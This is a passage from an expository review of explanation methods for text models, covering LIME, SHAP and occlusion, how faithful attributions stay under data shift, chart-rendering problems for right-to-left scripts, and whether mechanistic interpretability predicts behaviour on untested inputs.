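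In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people tried to tell whether a text was written by a person or an AI. Their accuracy was between 51.2% and 55.2% with five ordinary kinds of explanation, and 63.8% with explanations from a model trained on records of human decisions. This shows that explanations can improve decisions when their design accounts for how people use them, but the explanations were not attribution scores.

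In the same study, a language model given the untuned explanations was right 76.4% of the time, while people given the same explanations were close to chance. This is a reason not to replace human participants with language models. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) also warns that a language model standing in for a user can answer without using the explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) nevertheless replaces the user with a second model, trains it to imitate the first, and measures how much the explanations improve its accuracy. Such a test can compare how much information explanations contain, but it can't show that a person would notice "Posting" and draw the right conclusion.

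None of these studies had people identify a text model that would fail on new data. The 2016 newsgroups experiments are still the most direct evidence on whether attributions help people do this.

### Whether attributions stay faithful on new data

If a model behaves differently on unfamiliar texts, its explanations may become less reliable there too. In *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) trained BERT classifiers on one kind of review and explained their decisions on others. They used versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness for which higher scores are better. Sufficiency is the share of the prediction that the top-scored words preserve. Comprehensiveness is the fall in probability when those words are missing, divided by the fall when the whole text is blank.

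They expected the scores to drop outside the training domain, but the scores often rose. The table shows sufficiency for a classifier trained on Yelp reviews of businesses and tested on two sets of film reviews as well. Scaled attention multiplies attention weights by their gradients, and F1 is a measure of the classifier's accuracy:

| Test data | F1 | Random words | Gradient times input | Scaled attention |
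|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 96.9 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Short film reviews | 86.8 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Long film reviews | 88.6 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.34 |

The sufficiency of scaled attention rose from 0.32 on Yelp to 0.45 on short film reviews, but that of random words rose more, so scaled attention's lead fell from 0.09 to 0.04. On long film reviews its lead was 0.16, larger than on Yelp, so a new domain does not always make explanations worse. The comprehensiveness of DeepLIFT rose from 0.16 on Yelp to 0.21 and 0.23 on the film reviews, but its lead over random words stayed at 0.04.

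One possible cause is that classifiers are less confident on unfamiliar texts. Suppose that removing the top-ranked words lowers the predicted probability by 0.05. If a blank text lowers it by 0.5, comprehensiveness is 0.10. If the classifier is less confident and a blank text lowers it by only 0.2, comprehensiveness rises to 0.25, although the words have the same effect. Chrysostomou and Aletras therefore recommend trusting an attribution method on new data only if it beats random scores there.

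Some of their examples suggest that explanations can still reveal a mismatch between the training data and the new data. In a film review that contained both "funny" and "behavior", classifiers trained on film reviews gave weight to "funny", while the one trained on Yelp concentrated on "behavior", which is more relevant to restaurant service. A user who saw this might reasonably doubt that the Yelp classifier was suitable for film reviews.

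Their tests included none of the three black-box methods. Zhao, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2022) tested eight methods, including LIME and Gradient SHAP, in *On the Impact of Temporal Concept Drift on Model Explanations*, a follow-up from the same university. They trained BERT classifiers on older texts and tested them on texts from the same period and from two later ones. For Yelp, the training reviews ended in 2018 and the last test set ran from 2021 to January 2022. Scaled attention scored more than twice as well as random words on Yelp in every period, but LIME and Gradient SHAP did not beat random words.

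Faithfulness did not consistently fall as the texts became newer, even on datasets where the classifiers' accuracy did. LIME's poor results are therefore not good evidence that its explanations got worse over time. Zhao and colleagues also concluded that sufficiency is untrustworthy on both old and new texts, so the scores are a weak basis for judging LIME. The two studies do show that a faithfulness score from the training domain does not guarantee the same result in other domains.

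Developers often retrain a model when its data shifts, and explanations of the old model may no longer apply. Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, tested this with a fraud detector for card transactions and an explanation method designed for it. Explanations from the old detector were still informative about the retrained ones, but they were consistently less faithful than new explanations. Anyone relying on a list of important features should therefore produce a new one after each retraining.

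Attributions can also help detect shift automatically. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) compares the distribution of attribution scores on new data with the distribution on earlier data, a comparison that requires no correct labels. In a test on census data where a new ethnic group appeared, LIME and SHAP detected the shift about equally well, but LIME was slower and less stable. A change in the scores shows that the model is using its inputs differently, but checking whether its accuracy has fallen still requires some correct labels.

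### Explanations that readers cannot read

A moderator can't spot a suspicious word on a chart if its label is illegible. In September 2026, *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* reported that standard LIME and SHAP charts have illegible labels in Urdu, Arabic, Persian and Hebrew, which are written from right to left. The attribution scores are correct, but the plotting library Matplotlib draws the letters in the wrong order. In the three languages that use Arabic script, it also fails to join letters that should connect.

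The paper measured the damage by drawing 200 important words per language and reading them back with text-recognition software. The table gives the share of characters that came back wrong, where 0 is perfect. The workaround is a common fix that joins and reorders the letters before Matplotlib draws them:

| Language | Default, Matplotlib 3.10.8 | Workaround, 3.10.8 | Default, 3.11.0 | Workaround, 3.11.0 |
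|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.820 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.839 |
| Persian | 0.838 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.815 |
| Hebrew | 0.842 | 0.131 | 0.147 | 0.838 |
| Urdu | 0.979 | 0.998 | 0.344 | 0.981 |

The workaround never worked for Urdu, because the font lacks the special characters that the workaround uses. Version 3.11.0, released in June 2026, largely fixes the default charts, but it reverses text that the workaround has already reordered. A team that adopted the workaround will get unreadable charts after upgrading, with no error message. The remaining error rate for Urdu is close to that of the recognition software itself, which misread about 37% of characters even in correctly drawn reference text. No native readers took part, so the figures measure whether software can recover the words, and people may read more or less than it can.

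## What input tests show about a model's internal workings

Even an accurate list of important words does not show how the model uses them. Occlusion, LIME and SHAP give behavioural explanations, which describe how a model's outputs depend on its inputs. A mechanistic explanation describes the internal computation that produces the outputs. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on mechanisms, a mechanistic explanation has to show how a model transforms and combines information across its layers. Researchers often express such an explanation as a circuit, a graph of internal components that affect one another.

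### Two programs with the same outputs

None of the three methods can distinguish models that return the same output for every input. Suppose two programs both return a 0.9 probability of "negative" if a text contains at least one word from a list of negative words, and 0.5 otherwise. The first counts the negative words and checks whether the total is above zero. The second looks up the text's words one at a time and stops at the first one on the list.

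For "dull, boring, tedious", the first program reaches a count of three, while the second stops at "dull" without reading the other two words. But both return the same probabilities for all eight combinations of kept words, and the three methods use only those probabilities. Each word therefore scores 0 with occlusion, 0.10 with equally weighted LIME and 0.133 with SHAP, whichever program is running.

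"The model used this word" therefore means that the output depends on the word, though it sounds like a description of how the model computes the output. "Boring" has a positive Shapley value for both programs because adding it to a text without the other two words would raise the probability, yet the second program never reads "boring" when it classifies the full review. Occlusion's zeros don't show how a program works either, since the first program reads and counts all three words.

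Gradient methods have the same limit even though they use the weights. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this a virtue and call it implementation invariance. They argue that networks with equal outputs for all inputs should receive identical scores, because otherwise the scores might reflect unimportant details of the implementation. DeepLIFT, unlike gradients, can give such networks different scores.

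Real networks can also match in output but work differently inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that take a pixel's coordinates and return its colour, so one picture shows a network's output for every input. Visitors to a website bred the first network by repeatedly choosing among variations until it drew a skull. The researchers trained the second to draw the same skull, and the two pictures are nearly identical. In the first network, the skull's left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, but in the second it appears only in the last. Changing one weight in the first network can alter the height of the mouth and leave the rest of the skull intact, while similar changes to the second distort the whole picture.

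This difference would matter to someone who planned to modify the network, but it does not affect the network's present outputs. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have the same internal disorder, but small networks that each draw one picture are only weak evidence for this.

Input tests can still rule out some mechanisms. If swapping two words changes the output, the model does more than count words. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly gave 9 as the total of 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers but gave 10 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. A single addition procedure that ignored the kind of object would have given the same total both times.

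### Why behaviour may be enough

People affected by a decision usually want to know what in their case led to it and what would have changed it, and the answer is the same for both programs. Butler and colleagues give the example of a physician who uses a language model to help with a diagnosis and must explain the decision to a patient. The patient would benefit from hearing that the diagnosis depended on two symptoms together, but not from hearing which parts of the network were active.

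Behavioural explanations also work for any model that accepts queries. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that methods for scoring internal components are, by contrast, inherently specific to one model. A neuron in one network may have no counterpart in another.

Mechanistic explanations can also fail to be unique. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on simple logical rules so that they could list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, that one circuit could have several interpretations, and that several algorithms could pass tests of whether the network implements them.

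The problem also affects transcoders, which are simpler substitutes that researchers fit to parts of a network to make it easier to read. A transcoder may match the original's outputs by a different mechanism. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares this to sorting algorithms, which can produce the same list by different steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a small network with a known mechanism, where the transcoder replaced a multi-step calculation with a sum of one-step calculations.

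These results show that having a model's weights does not guarantee a correct account of its mechanism. The weights may still be useful, since anyone who could read the code of the two programs would see that only one of them stops early.

### Predicting inputs that nobody has tested

The strongest argument for studying a model's mechanisms is that understanding them may let people predict what it will do on inputs unlike any already tested. LIME's explanations of the newsgroups classifier helped people predict its failure on new web pages without looking at its weights. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore goes too far when it calls such prediction "arguably impossible" without an understanding of the model's internals. But in the newsgroups case, the explanations highlighted "Posting", an obviously irrelevant word. The argument for studying mechanisms is more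 convincing when two possible causes always occur together in the tested inputs.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, created this situation with strings of parentheses. A model could label every training string correctly by either of two rules:

- Counting: answer "true" if the string has as many opening as closing parentheses.
- Nesting: answer "true" only if, in addition, the closing parentheses never outnumber the opening ones at any point when reading from the left.

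Every training string satisfied both rules or neither. The rules disagree on ")(", which has equal numbers in the wrong order.

Whether input tests can separate the rules depends on which altered strings they try. Take the string "()()", with a target score of 1 for "true" and 0 for "false", and count the empty string as true under both rules. Deleting one parenthesis makes the numbers unequal, so both rules then give "false" and occlusion cannot tell them apart. SHAP also deletes the first and last parentheses together, which leaves ")(":

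| Rule the model follows | Occlusion scores, left to right | Shapley values, left to right |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Nesting | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.083, −0.083, −0.083, 0.083 |

The Shapley values differ, although few readers could work out the nesting rule from them. Querying the model directly with ")(" would be clearer, but only someone who already suspected the two rules would think to do it.

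Li and colleagues trained 270 small transformers on these strings, and all reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar ones. On 1,000 new strings where the rules disagree, some models followed the counting rule and some the nesting rule. A third group seemed to rely only on the first symbol. On familiar strings, some models had at least one attention head (a unit that controls which tokens the model draws on) that distinguished the positions where closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones. These models usually followed the nesting rule on the new strings.

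This is good evidence that a model's internals can show how it will generalise when its answers to familiar inputs don't. However, when the researchers disabled the attention patterns, models with one type of these heads followed the nesting rule less well, while models with another type followed it better. The effects on familiar strings were also only weakly correlated with the effects on new ones (0.24). An internal sign can therefore predict behaviour without causing it, and the results of a causal test on familiar inputs may not apply to new ones. The researchers also had hundreds of models whose behaviour on new strings they could check, an advantage that someone examining a single commercial model lacks.

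In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) worked with a larger model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. One task is to determine whether an item's price lies between two bounds. Part of the model's internal state holds an intermediate result, such as whether the price is above the lower bound. The method copies this part from a new question into the model's processing of questions the model answers correctly, and checks whether the outputs change as they would under the known algorithm. If they don't, the method predicts that the model's answer to the new question is wrong.

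They measured the probability that a method rates a correct answer above an incorrect one. When they changed the currency format in the price questions, this was 0.856 for their method and 0.631 for the model's confidence in its output. Their method did best in eight of ten tests with altered questions. On unaltered multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects, it scored lower than confidence, at 0.785 against 0.810. This is probably because researchers know much less about how the model answers those questions. The experiment shows that internal information is useful, but it did not include occlusion, LIME or SHAP, so it does not show that internal information predicts better than input tests do.

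*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that comes closer to comparing the two approaches. Entrants receive an olympiad mathematics problem and a model that has solved it, and must predict whether the model will also solve altered versions. In early trials, a classifier that used the internal state of an 8-billion-parameter model was right up to 58% of the time, and one that used signals of the model's confidence while reasoning was right up to 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. The uncertainty was about 7 points for the first figure and 10 for the second, so neither approach is clearly ahead. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) likewise describes detecting failures to generalise as a significant challenge for current interpretability.

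The disagreement is therefore mainly about prediction on untested inputs, and an experiment could address it using models that agree on familiar inputs but differ on a hidden set of new ones. One group of researchers would get LIME and SHAP explanations and a fixed number of queries, which they could not use on the hidden inputs. A second group would get the weights, and a third would get only the models' outputs on the familiar inputs. Each group would then predict the outputs on the hidden set. If the second group did clearly better than the first with similar resources, that would be strong evidence in favor of studying mechanisms. If the first group did as well as the second, people who want predictions would have little reason to ask for the weights.

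### Occlusion inside the network

The two approaches share many techniques. Switching off an internal component and measuring the change in output is occlusion applied inside the network. Zhang and colleagues also list counterparts to SHAP and LIME. Neuron Shapley computes Shapley values for neurons, and COAR fits a linear model to the effects of removing components, as LIME does with words.

Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX, their method for finding interactions between words, to the attention heads of Llama 3.1. They set the outputs of different combinations of heads to zero and used the model's accuracy on history questions as the target score. ProxySPEX was better than a linear model at choosing which heads to keep. Interactions between heads in the same layer were stronger in the later layers.

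Setting an attention head's output to zero is a removal rule, so it raises the same questions as deleting a word. The rest of the network may never have received zeros from that head in training. Heads can also be redundant, as the words "dull", "boring" and "tedious" can be, so switching off any one of them does not change the output. A high score for a head shows that the output depends on it, but not what the head computes.

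Butler and colleagues call learning which combinations of inputs matter "a vital precursor and complement" to asking how the model computes with them. This order makes sense for a single decision. If "never" and "fails" matter only together, a researcher can look for where the network combines information about the two words. But the parentheses experiment suggests that researchers can also start inside the model, using an attention pattern to choose new inputs to test.

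### SHAP scores for internal features

Many researchers now study a model's internal features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to represent the model's internal state as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognisable thing, such as a topic or tone. SHAP can score these features the same way it scores words.

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether such scores match the features' actual effects. They used GPT-2 Small, film reviews, and an autoencoder with 32,768 features. They trained two classifiers to predict a review's sentiment from the features and explained both with SHAP. They then raised each of 116 features inside GPT-2 and measured how this changed its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. The table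 shows the rank correlation between the SHAP scores and these effects:

| Classifier | Importance (size of the effect) | Direction (sign included) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Small neural network | 0.279 | −0.157 |

The correlations for importance are weak but statistically significant, and those for direction are not significant. When Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated the test with ten random selections of 20 features, no result remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. SHAP agreed fairly well with integrated gradients for the neural network (a correlation of 0.62), but neither matched the measured effects closely.

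The result for direction may be due more to averaging than to SHAP. The scores in the table are averages over 2,000 reviews. For the linear classifier, a feature's average score is its weight times the difference between its mean in those reviews and its mean in 100 reference reviews. Both sets of reviews come from the same collection, so the difference is mostly chance. A feature with a weight of 2 and a mean of 0.50 scores −0.04 if its reference mean is 0.52, and +0.04 if it is 0.48. The linear classifier's weights, which don't depend on this difference, had a correlation of 0.410 with the direction of the effects. In a separate test that switched off features active in individual reviews, SHAP scores for each review correlated positively but weakly with direction, at 0.144 for the linear classifier and 0.094 for the neural network.

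A second difficulty is that SHAP explained the added classifiers, while the interventions measured GPT-2 itself. A classifier can use a feature that has little influence on GPT-2's next word, and SHAP would then correctly give that feature a high score.
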